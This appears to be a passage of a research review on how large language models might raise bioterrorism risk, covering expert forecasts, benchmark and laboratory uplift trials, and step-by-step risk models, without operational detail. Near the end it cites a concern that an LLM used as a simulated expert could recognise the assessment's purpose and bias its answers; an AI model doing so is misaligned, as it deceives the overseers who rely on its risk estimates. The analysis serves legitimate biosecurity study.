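Some scenarios concerned written tests. In one, LLMs match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, and in another they do well on long-form questions about creating biological threats. Other scenarios concerned what non-experts could do with an LLM's help, such as synthesising living influenza virus. The scenario with the highest median forecasts combined three results: LLMs enable 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza, produce plausible plans for an attack, and help non-experts obtain DNA with both legitimate and harmful uses 90% of the time.

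The table gives the medians from *AI and Biological Risk*, with the increase over each group's baseline in brackets.

| Scenario | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| LLMs match the top team on the VCT | 1.5% (5 times) | 0.7% (1.8 times) |
| Combination of three results | 2.3% (7.7 times) | 3% (7.9 times) |

The superforecasters' results were similar to the experts' for the baseline and the combined scenario but not for the VCT, although the Forecasting Research Institute describes the two groups' results as similar. The experts added 1.2 percentage points for the VCT result, while the superforecasters added about 0.3. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were far less worried than the experts about engineered pandemics. In this survey, their baseline was slightly higher than the experts', and they were more worried in the worst scenario. However,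 there were only 22 superforecasters, so their median lies midway between the 11th and 12th answers, and the difference between the baselines of 0.3% and 0.38% could be due to one or two forecasters.

The superforecasters seem to have wanted evidence that LLMs help real people before raising their forecasts much. That is reasonable, since answering questions about failed experiments doesn't show that a model can help someone complete one. The experts may have had good reason to give the written test more weight. Seth Donoughe of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, who co-wrote the study, told TIME that safety experts have long regarded troubleshooting as a major obstacle for terrorist groups. People who have spent years in a laboratory know how much of the work is finding out why something failed. The median forecasts alone don't show which group was right.

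The forecasts cover accidents as well as terrorism. An LLM that is good at troubleshooting would also help legitimate scientists do more work with dangerous viruses, so a respondent could have raised their forecast mainly because they expected more laboratory leaks.

### Safeguards and DNA screening

The institute also asked respondents how much two sets of measures would reduce the risk if AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The first would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The second would require makers of synthetic DNA and RNA in major economies to screen their customers and orders.

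In the 50% scenario, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% without the measures and 0.4% with both. The measures removed about nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the baseline. In the 10% scenario, the two measures together also brought the risk close to the baseline.

The 0.4% estimate isn't enough to calculate how much each set of measures would reduce the risk. If the two sets worked independently and each removed the same share of the added risk, either alone would remove about two-thirds of it and leave a total risk of about 0.6%. But the 0.4% is also compatible with one set accounting for nearly all of the reduction. Safeguards on LLMs can at most remove the risk that LLMs add, whereas screening also obstructs attackers who don't use LLMs, so it could in principle reduce the total risk below 0.3%.

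The condition that models be proprietary is easy to miss, because the key findings in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* mention only protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening. A jailbreak safeguard does little good if people can download the model and remove it. *AI and Biological Risk* argues that open models can probably already give useful advice to a terrorist group that includes trained biologists. If so, keeping later models proprietary would limit any further increase in risk, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation, and 0.4% would be too optimistic a forecast of what these measures could achieve now.

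The risk returned to near the baseline in both scenarios, which is also a little suspicious. If safeguards and screening stop a fixed share of would-be attackers, more should get through when 50% of non-experts have the skill than when 10% do. The remaining difference might be too small to notice if the measures stop nearly everyone. Respondents might also have assumed that fixing the problem would return the risk to their own baseline.

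### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

The experts estimated the risk of an epidemic in a world where LLMs had passed the test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Such a world would differ in many other ways from the one they expected, so their answers do not show that this ability by itself makes an epidemic five times more likely. TIME nevertheless headlined its article "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", and began by saying that human-caused pandemics might be five times more likely than a year earlier. The institute also uses causal language, describing safeguards as nearly negating "the risk increase from AI capabilities".

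The most important difference is the speed of AI progress. Someone who expected LLMs to match the virologists in 2032, and is asked to imagine it happening in early 2026, will conclude that AI is advancing much faster than they thought. By 2028, AI systems might also be better at planning, designing biological molecules and carrying out long tasks without supervision. The 1.5% estimate reflects all of these expectations, which the test doesn't measure.

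In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that AI progress is fast, and LLMs pass the test by early 2026 only in that case. The risk of an epidemic in 2028 is 1.5% if progress is fast and 0.17% if it is slow, which gives the experts' baseline of 0.3%. Now suppose that progress is fast, but developers remove only the skill of troubleshooting virology experiments from every model. If the risk falls from 1.5% to 1.0%, the skill causes 0.5 percentage points of risk. The forecast conditional on LLMs passing the test is 1.2 points above the baseline, so the skill accounts for less than half of the difference, and the rest reflects fast AI progress in general.

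The forecasts could also understate the causal effect the skill would have if no one responded to it. If LLMs passed the test, AI companies would probably tighten their safeguards and governments might act. Faster AI progress might also speed up vaccine development. A forecaster who expects these changes will give a lower number than one who doesn't.

The forecasts of what safeguards would achieve have the same problem. If all major economies had made DNA screening compulsory, they would probably also be doing other things to reduce biological risk, such as spending more on disease surveillance. If respondents imagined such a world, some of the reduction from 1.25% to 0.4% comes from policies that weren't in the question. Or they may have imagined governments acting only after a frightening near miss, in which case the reduction understates how much screening would lower the risk in calmer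 circumstances.

The conditional forecast and the causal effect are useful for different decisions. A health ministry deciding how many masks to store needs the conditional forecast, because it has to know how high the risk is, whatever the reason. An AI company deciding whether to remove virology from a model's training data needs the causal effect, and the survey gives only a rough idea of that. A survey could ask about the causal effect directly by having respondents compare two worlds that have the same overall level of AI but differ in whether LLMs can troubleshoot virology experiments, though respondents might find that hard to imagine.

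### After the test result

LLMs passed the VCT threshold within months of the survey. By the formula above, once *T* is certain, a person's overall forecast must equal their forecast given *T*, unless they have learned something else since. The median expert's forecast should therefore have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%.

Parry and colleagues provide a partial check, because they began surveying 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after this had happened. They asked about an outbreak in the same year, with the same thresholds. The median forecast was 0.3%, but it should have been between the earlier superforecasters' 0.7% and the earlier experts' 1.5% if the new respondents had thought as the earlier ones said they would.

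This doesn't prove that the original experts failed to update, because the panels differed and the later one had a larger share of superforecasters. Some respondents may not have known about the result, and others may have thought that better safeguards had offset it. A virologist who had assumed that only a revolutionary AI system could match the best team might also have decided, when a chatbot did it, that the test was easier than it looked. Respondents could then consistently lower the conditional forecast to match the baseline instead of raising the baseline.

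A less flattering explanation is that people predict they would raise their forecasts a lot if a hypothetical result occurred, then barely change them when it does. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to find out whether their forecasts had risen as they said they would. That would be much more informative than comparing two different panels.

The two surveys agree closely on one point. Parry and colleagues asked what the risk would be if half of the novices in a future trial completed a set of core laboratory tasks, and the median answer was 1.3%. In the 2025 survey, the median expert gave 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The tasks differ, but most respondents to the later survey thought that success at one would go with success at the other. The agreement suggests that the answers are repeatable, but it is weaker evidence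 that they are accurate, because the same institute wrote both sets of questions and some of the later respondents had probably seen the published figures.

### The width behind the medians

The institute's chart of the experts' forecasts shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval indicates how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts, and it is much narrower than the range of the experts' opinions. With 46 answers, such an interval runs roughly from the 16th lowest answer to the 31st, so about two-thirds of the answers would fall outside it.

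The later survey gives a better idea of how far people disagree. A quarter of its respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. These quartiles differ by a factor of 200, compared with a factor of five between the experts' baseline and their forecast for the VCT scenario, so the risk estimate depends more on whose forecast we believe than on which of the two scenarios we are in. Parry and colleagues found that the range narrowed considerably after respondents saw the results of a real trial and each other's forecasts, which may be partly due to learning and partly to conformity.

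### Coherence and anchoring

The experts' median estimate was 1.5% if LLMs matched virologists on a written test, but only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. This order is strange because the second scenario seems much more alarming, since it describes what people can do and not just what a model can answer. The answers aren't strictly contradictory, because neither scenario includes the other, and the difference may be smaller than the error in either median. Still, if respondents had been thinking through the steps of an attack, we would expect the influenza scenario to have a much higher median.

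Respondents may instead have used 1.5% to mean "clearly worse than now". The Forecasting Research Institute says that the median rose to 1.5% for several of the hypothetical capabilities, as we would expect if people chose a multiplier that felt large and applied it repeatedly. If so, the answers would be poor evidence about which capability is most dangerous, even if the general level is about right.

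Two other biases push the conditional forecasts in opposite directions. People who have just written down 0.3% tend to stay too close to it when they adjust, so the forecasts may be too low. But a long list of alarming scenarios suggests to respondents that their forecasts should change, and a respondent who thinks LLMs make no difference would have to write the same number 13 times. The institute could measure both effects by giving some respondents only one scenario and no baseline question.

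### Whether people who misjudge AI can judge its consequences

The announcement *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* acknowledges that both groups "significantly underestimate AI progress". The groups were wrong by five years or more about what AI could already do, so a sceptic could reasonably doubt their views on how it will affect the risk of an epidemic.

A defender of the survey can answer that predicting when an AI capability will arrive and judging its effects are separate skills. The conditional questions told respondents to assume the capability existed, so they only needed to know what stops people from making and releasing viruses, and how much a good adviser would help. Biologists and biosecurity researchers understand these things better than AI developers do.

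This defence is only partly convincing. When judging how much an adviser would help, respondents who thought the VCT result was at least five years away may have pictured something far more capable than the chatbots that achieved it. In that case the 1.5% is too high for the LLMs of 2025. They also assumed slow progress when estimating the baseline, so it probably included too little risk from the AI systems that will exist in 2028.

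The researchers told TIME that the results point in an ominous direction even if readers don't take the exact numbers too seriously. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, said that AI capabilities expected soon "could meaningfully increase the risk", but added that there are good policy responses. The direction is the most secure finding but also the least surprising, since few people would expect better advice on virology to make epidemics less likely. It still counts against the view that hands-on laboratory skill is so hard to teach that LLMs make no difference, because three-quarters of the panel had laboratory expertise and the median expert did not hold that view. However, the size of the increase matters a great deal in deciding how much to spend on safeguards, and a respondent who accepted the direction could have given 0.4% as easily as 1.5%.

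## How forecasts of AI's help to would-be attackers compared with results

LLMs matched expert virologists on a written test sooner than most forecasters expected, but they helped beginners in a real laboratory less than most forecasters expected.

### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of multiple-choice questions, with images, about what went wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. Specialists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in April 2025. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

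The o3 model also met the 2025 survey's higher threshold of matching the best team of virologists, whose members could pool their knowledge. Most respondents had expected this to happen after 2030, but it happened about two months after the survey closed. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of mathematics and reading.

Scores have since risen further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, more than two and a half times the expert average.

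A high score on the VCT shows that an LLM can give good advice when someone asks a good question. Experts wrote the test's questions in technical language, but a beginner might not notice that an experiment had gone wrong, let alone describe the problem precisely. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, add that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer and that the VCT doesn't measure hands-on skill.

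### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether beginners could put the advice to use. Between June and August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but not LLMs, and 77 to a group that could use both. The LLMs came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and lacked the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants knew what they had to produce but received no instructions for producing it. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

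The main measure was whether a participant finished three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate by itself. Together these resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 people without LLMs finished all three (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with LLMs (5.2%). The difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.76), and two more successes in the LLM group would have given that group the higher rate.

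Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict these two figures. The table gives the median predictions and the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
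| Trial's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists' medians were furthest from the actual success rates, even though virologists know this work best. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it. But only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

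Because so few participants finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance (its statistical power) of finding a significant difference if AI doubled the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI tripled the odds, the chance was 73%.

Low statistical power does not explain the gap between the median forecast and the result, however. If LLM users had a 27% chance of finishing, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. With the superforecasters' forecast of 16%, it would be about 1 in 280.

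Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task, including a warm-up and an extension that did not count towards the main result.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
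| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was significant across all participants, although cell growing came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of LLM users and 62.5% of the others succeeded at growing cells, a significant difference. This result deserves less weight than the main one because it leaves out people who dropped out and is one of several comparisons. LLM users also completed this task about six days sooner, and they did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

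Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimate that LLMs multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. LLMs probably helped a little, but the trial didn't prove it. The virologists predicted that LLMs would raise the success rate by only a third, so their forecast looks much more accurate on this measure than on the earlier one.

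### Why LLMs helped so little

If the main obstacle was a lack of tacit knowledge (skill learned by doing), better LLMs might not help much more. Several of the trial's findings suggest that it was. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single LLM. LLM users lost confidence in their assistants over the weeks, while people without LLMs became more convinced that one would have helped them. Participants who used LLMs more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Some LLM users may have used their assistants badly, since 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped an LLM diagnose a problem.

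The other possibility is that the LLMs gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. According to the notebooks, only 29 people in the LLM group had used materials and a method that could have worked, whereas the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing the right materials. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that had made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. Choosing materials and a method requires planning but no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes.

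The 41% may be too high for everyone else, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues work at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and SecureBio has taken a side in this debate. Its researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience. Still, the notebooks are good evidence that planning errors stopped many participants before their manual skill mattered. This is important for forecasts because developers can correct an LLM's bad advice much faster than beginners can gain manual skill.

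### How the forecasters responded

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and surveyed them again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This is a small change for people who had expected LLMs to more than double the success rate. Perhaps many of them were mostly worried about accidents, trained attackers or future LLMs, in which case a trial of beginners using 2025 models would not affect their estimates much. They may also have been reluctant to change an estimate they had already given.

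The hypothetical fivefold uplift, with 25% of LLM users succeeding in a 2026 repeat, had a larger effect, raising the median risk to 0.7%. This is hard to reconcile with the forecasters' original answers. Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of LLM users to succeed in the real trial, yet the median risk was only 0.3%. The larger ratio between the groups in the imagined trial, five instead of 2.3, shouldn't matter much to the total risk, because an attacker with an LLM is no more dangerous when people without one do worse. The medians may come from different forecasters, or forecasters may raise their estimates whenever a question describes a dramatic finding.

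### Forecasts of repeat trials

After seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the LLM group to finish the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The forecasters agreed surprisingly closely about 2026, given that their earlier forecasts had been badly wrong. The middle half of their answers ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77.

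Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models, so it is too early to say whether these forecasts are holding. The reanalysis of the DNA task gives some reason to think they are too low. If all 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials for that task had received correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 32% of the group would have passed, double the actual share. If the share finishing all three core tasks also doubled, it would be about 10%, close to the forecast for 2030. This rough calculation assumes that people with better plans would have been as skilled as those who succeeded.

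A repeat of the same size might not settle the matter. In a group of 77, success rates of 7% and 11% correspond to about five and eight people, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Such trials are also slow to repeat. METR reports that the original trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and that developers released four new frontier models while it ran. METR suggests running such trials every six months and using them to check what can be learned from faster tests. In October 2026, the UVA School of Data Science announced funding for a study of how closely benchmark scores track practical laboratory ability (*Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*).

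### What later trials measured

The later uplift trials cover work done on paper or on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of tasks. The novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, compares this result with Active Site's and suggests that LLMs may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

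Results for planning an attack are less dramatic. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased LLM. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which involved the LLM. The LLM did not materially improve the biological plans, which showed the least improvement of the four types. The more sceptical of two panels gave the LLM-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon.

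To count as "material", an improvement had to be statistically significant and amount to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when participants wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. Smaller benefits did not count. Differences between the tasks may also help explain the contrast with Zhang and colleagues' result, since an LLM can answer many separate questions correctly and still leave a beginner with a plan that fails at one step.

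Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller planning trial in November that compared Reflection's new model with another LLM, Kimi K3. That comparison can help a company decide whether releasing its model would add to the existing danger, but it can't show how much more either model helps an attacker than the internet does. Reflection is also in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models, which could provide the first real check on the forecast for 2026.

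Some indirect evidence suggests that laboratory work remains a bottleneck. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that working scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. But scientists already have the basic skills that novices lack, so an LLM could be valuable to novices even if it is of little use to scientists at the bench.

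### A capability timeline from 2025

In the second half of 2025, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong published median forecasts that LLMs would give novices substantial help with known biological weapons by late 2025, help experts develop new ones by late 2026, and help novices develop new ones by early 2028. The contributor based the first two levels of help on thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies, so readers can check those two forecasts against the companies' later assessments.

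In September 2026 Anthropic was treating its latest models as past the novice threshold, which is consistent with the forecast. Anthropic says it assumes this as a precaution and that it is hard to be confident a model meets the threshold. It had also been unable to rule out that an earlier model met it in 2025, before the timeline appeared, so the forecast date was too late if the threshold counts as reached once a developer cannot rule it out. Nobody has yet shown that LLMs have reached the threshold if it requires novices to succeed in a laboratory.

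Anthropic concluded in the same document that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for new weapons, which requires a model to replace scarce expert talent. Biology experts rated the model's help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. They found the model weak at producing new ideas and prone to errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. In a separate exercise on protecting crops, though, teams of general biologists working with LLM specialists did almost as well as teams that included plant disease specialists.

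The late-2026 date may therefore turn out to be slightly early, although the year isn't over and Anthropic has changed the wording of its threshold since the forecast. Missing by a few months would be weak evidence against the forecast, because the date was a median, meaning the forecaster thought the event was equally likely to happen before or after it.

### From uplift to attacks

People who predicted the trial well may not be good judges of the risk of an attack. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 most accurate respondents, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their original median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents, and it fell to 0.10% after they saw the results. But they disagreed widely. A quarter of them had originally put the risk at 0.01% or less, and another quarter had put it at 0.725% or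 more, about 70 times as high. The accuracy ranking is also based on 12 questions about a single trial, so anyone who guessed that beginners would struggle probably did well on most of them.

The two forecasting errors don't show whether to raise or lower an estimate of outbreak risk. Someone who thought that powerful LLMs were years away, but would greatly help beginners once they arrived, made two mistakes. The first lowers the estimate and the second raises it, so the estimate could be about right by chance.

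The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that make its success rates hard to apply. Participants had free materials and equipment, and they did not have to hide their work or join the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have none of these advantages, but might have more than eight weeks, more determination than a paid volunteer, some scientific training, or a friend to ask. METR notes that the trial directly tested only what novices can do, and that studies of expert teams would be much harder to run.

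Even a repeat study that found a fivefold uplift would provide no evidence about how many people want to start an epidemic or what happens after they make a virus.

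## How models break an attack into steps

A decomposition model combines estimates of AI's help with estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm they would do. In its general form, the expected harm per year is

*N* × *a* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ × *H*.

*N* is the number of people or groups capable of making an attempt, *a* is the average number of attempts each makes per year, each *p* is the chance of passing one step, and *H* is the average harm from a successful attack. Without *H*, the formula gives the expected number of successful attacks per year. When successful attacks are rare, this number is almost the same as the annual probability of at least one.

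In an invented example, 100 people each make an attempt once every 50 years on average, so there are two attempts a year. An attack has five steps, and attackers complete each one 30% of the time. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.3^5, or 0.24%, and the annual risk is about 0.5%. If AI raises the chance at every step to 40%, the annual risk rises to 2.0%, more than four times as high. If AI instead makes one step certain and doesn't affect the others, the risk is only 3.3 times as high. Modest help with every step can therefore be more dangerous than help that guarantees success at one step.

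The definition of "capable" has to match the step probabilities. A modeller who counts only trained biologists in *N* but uses novices' success rates for the steps has allowed for lack of skill twice.

### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the step probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is the chance of passing that step for attackers who have passed all the earlier steps. Attackers who get that far are usually more skilled than average. Suppose half of the attackers in the example pass each step 55% of the time and the other half 5%. The average is still 30%, so a modeller who treats the steps as independent gets 0.24%. The true figure is 2.5%, about ten times as high, because nearly all the successes come from the skilled half.

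Uncertainty about AI has the same effect. If AI is equally likely to raise every step's chance of success to 55% or to leave every step at 5%, the attack's expected chance of success is again 2.5%. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and point out that AI capabilities tend to improve together. Most current models nevertheless assume that their parameters are independent, which these researchers say is rarely justified. Accounting for correlations takes a lot of work, because five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten have 45. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also find that published estimates tend to overlook these dependencies.

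A fairly simple remedy is to estimate the steps separately for each type of attacker, as Anterola and colleagues propose. They also note that a simple product understates the chance of success if an attacker can get past a step in several ways. If the routes are independent and the attacker can try them all, the chance of passing the step is

1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₘ),

where each *r* is the chance that one route works. Three routes with a 10% chance each give 27%. If two steps in a chain are like this, a model that includes only one route for each will understate the total about sevenfold.

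### From nuclear reactors to bioterrorism

Engineers developed this approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, for machines. According to Jackson and colleagues, its first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from a first failure to its possible outcomes. The approach works well when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail and have data on its parts.

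The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used event trees in its first bioterrorism risk assessment, completed in 2006. A 2004 presidential directive required it to assess biological threats every two years. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) reports that dozens of weapons experts estimated the probability of each choice a terrorist might make, such as the target and the agent. DHS multiplied these probabilities along each branch, used disease models to estimate the consequences, and ranked 28 agents by risk.

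DHS then asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the work. The published description of its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), lists mathematical mistakes that corrupted the results, models far more detailed than the data could support, and basic doubts about how DHS had represented terrorists. Parnell and colleagues, who all served on the review committee, argue that terrorists, unlike earthquakes or failing valves, choose whatever best achieves their aims and adapt to defences.

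They illustrate this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing those towers and those weapons, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weak, because any fully specified attack is unlikely in advance, and a model can still get the total risk right by adding up the probabilities of all the branches.

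The criticism is much stronger when the model is used to estimate the benefit of a defence. Suppose terrorists choose attack A 80% of the time and attack B 20% of the time, and that A kills 1,000 people and B kills 900. The expected death toll is 980. A new vaccine then cuts the deaths from A to 100. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 260, so the vaccine appears to prevent almost three-quarters of the deaths. If the terrorists learn about the vaccine and switch to B, the toll is 900, and the vaccine has prevented only 8%. The committee therefore wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each choice instead of taking it as an input, and suggested three kinds of model in which attackers respond to defences.

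DHS (2008) rejected much of this in its review of a draft. It replied that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered terrorists' aims and intelligence. It also objected that the committee's preferred models assume an attacker who always knows which choice will do the most harm, when even the US government can't always predict that after years of sophisticated modelling. DHS admitted one mathematical error but said it had not affected the results. Outsiders could not easily check this because DHS had originally classified the assessment as secret.

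The objection about all-knowing attackers is reasonable, and a model that assumes such attackers is best read as a worst case. But the first reply doesn't solve the problem with the vaccine. Analysts who allow for terrorists' intelligence can estimate what terrorists would do now, but DHS would have to ask them for new estimates for every defence it was considering.

### Which attackers matter most

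Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled an attack as a simple chain of independent steps to compare weak attackers, such as amateurs, with powerful ones, such as governments. They assumed that power among actors follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. In their model, an actor's chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero to near certainty.

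They found that if a biological catastrophe occurred, the person or group responsible would probably be powerful, even though weak actors are far more common, because a small disadvantage at each step becomes an enormous one over many steps. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the reversal. Suppose each of 10,000 weak actors has a 20% chance of passing each step, each of 10 powerful actors has a 90% chance, and everyone tries once.

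| Number of steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.13 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 |

Cutting the number of steps from seven to three barely helps powerful actors but makes weak actors over 600 times as likely to succeed. A technology that removes steps could therefore change which actors are most dangerous as well as the overall danger.

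The example assumes both groups are equally willing to attack. Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted this, because governments have little use for a weapon they can't aim. With seven steps, though, weak actors would have to try about 37 times as often as powerful ones to match their number of successes.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, apply the argument to an AI model that designs proteins. They judge that it could make four of the seven steps in their chain easier, and argue that this effectively shortens the chain. This is their answer to researchers who think a tool must affect the whole chain to add meaningfully to the risk. Qureshi and colleagues are right that affecting some of the steps can be enough, but making a step easier adds less risk than removing it. If AI doubled the weak actors' chances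 at four of the seven steps, to 40%, their expected successes would rise from 0.13 to 2.0, still fewer than the powerful actors'. If it removed those steps, the figure would be 80. The paper doesn't say how much easier the steps become. It uses words such as "realistic possibility" instead of numbers, to avoid making uncertain judgments seem objective.

### From benchmark scores to risk

In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a way to turn an AI model's test scores into an estimate of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has six steps:

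1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Build a model of each scenario from the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of passing each step and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose a benchmark that is relevant to each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change as AI did better on the benchmark.
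6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the uncertain inputs at random many times.

In the fifth step, experts see about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate the chance that an attacker would pass a given step of the attack using an LLM for which that task is the hardest it can reliably do. They might answer 20% for an easy task, 30% for a harder one and 50% for the hardest. Drawing a line through the answers gives an estimate for any LLM with known benchmark results. The experts follow the IDEA protocol, and one scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work.

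Each run of the simulation picks one expert and takes all the inputs from that person's ranges. This matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one step is usually pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps a 10% chance of success and another gives each step 50%. Multiplying each expert's answers and then averaging the two results gives a 1.6% chance that all five steps succeed. Averaging the two experts at each step before multiplying gives 0.24%.

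The method still leaves out some dependencies. SaferAI acknowledges that its model doesn't account for the possibility that more people might attempt an attack if success became more likely. If AI made success five times as likely and attracted twice as many attackers, the risk would rise tenfold instead of fivefold. SaferAI also warns that the method probably underestimates risks with fat tails, which is a serious limitation for epidemics.

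SaferAI has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. In one check, it secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

### Simulated experts

Few people understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack, so SaferAI also tried using an LLM in place of human experts. It gave the LLM five detailed cybersecurity personas and averaged their estimates. The estimates changed in sensible directions when SaferAI varied the attacker's skill, the defences or the difficulty of the benchmark task. They also closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts.

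These tests show consistency more than accuracy. Because the two human groups differ, an estimator has two chances to match one of them. The five personas also share whatever mistakes the LLM makes, so they are not equivalent to five independent experts.

Workshop participants wanted to see simulated experts tested, because human panels are slow and expensive, but some were doubtful. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, since the tools that estimate the risk have the same design as the systems under assessment. A more capable LLM might even recognise the purpose of the exercise and bias its answers. They also cite research in which different LLMs gave inconsistent answers and favoured well-documented situations, which engineered epidemics are not. Even if simulated experts became as accurate as human ones, policymakers might trust them less.

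### Applying the method to biological thresholds

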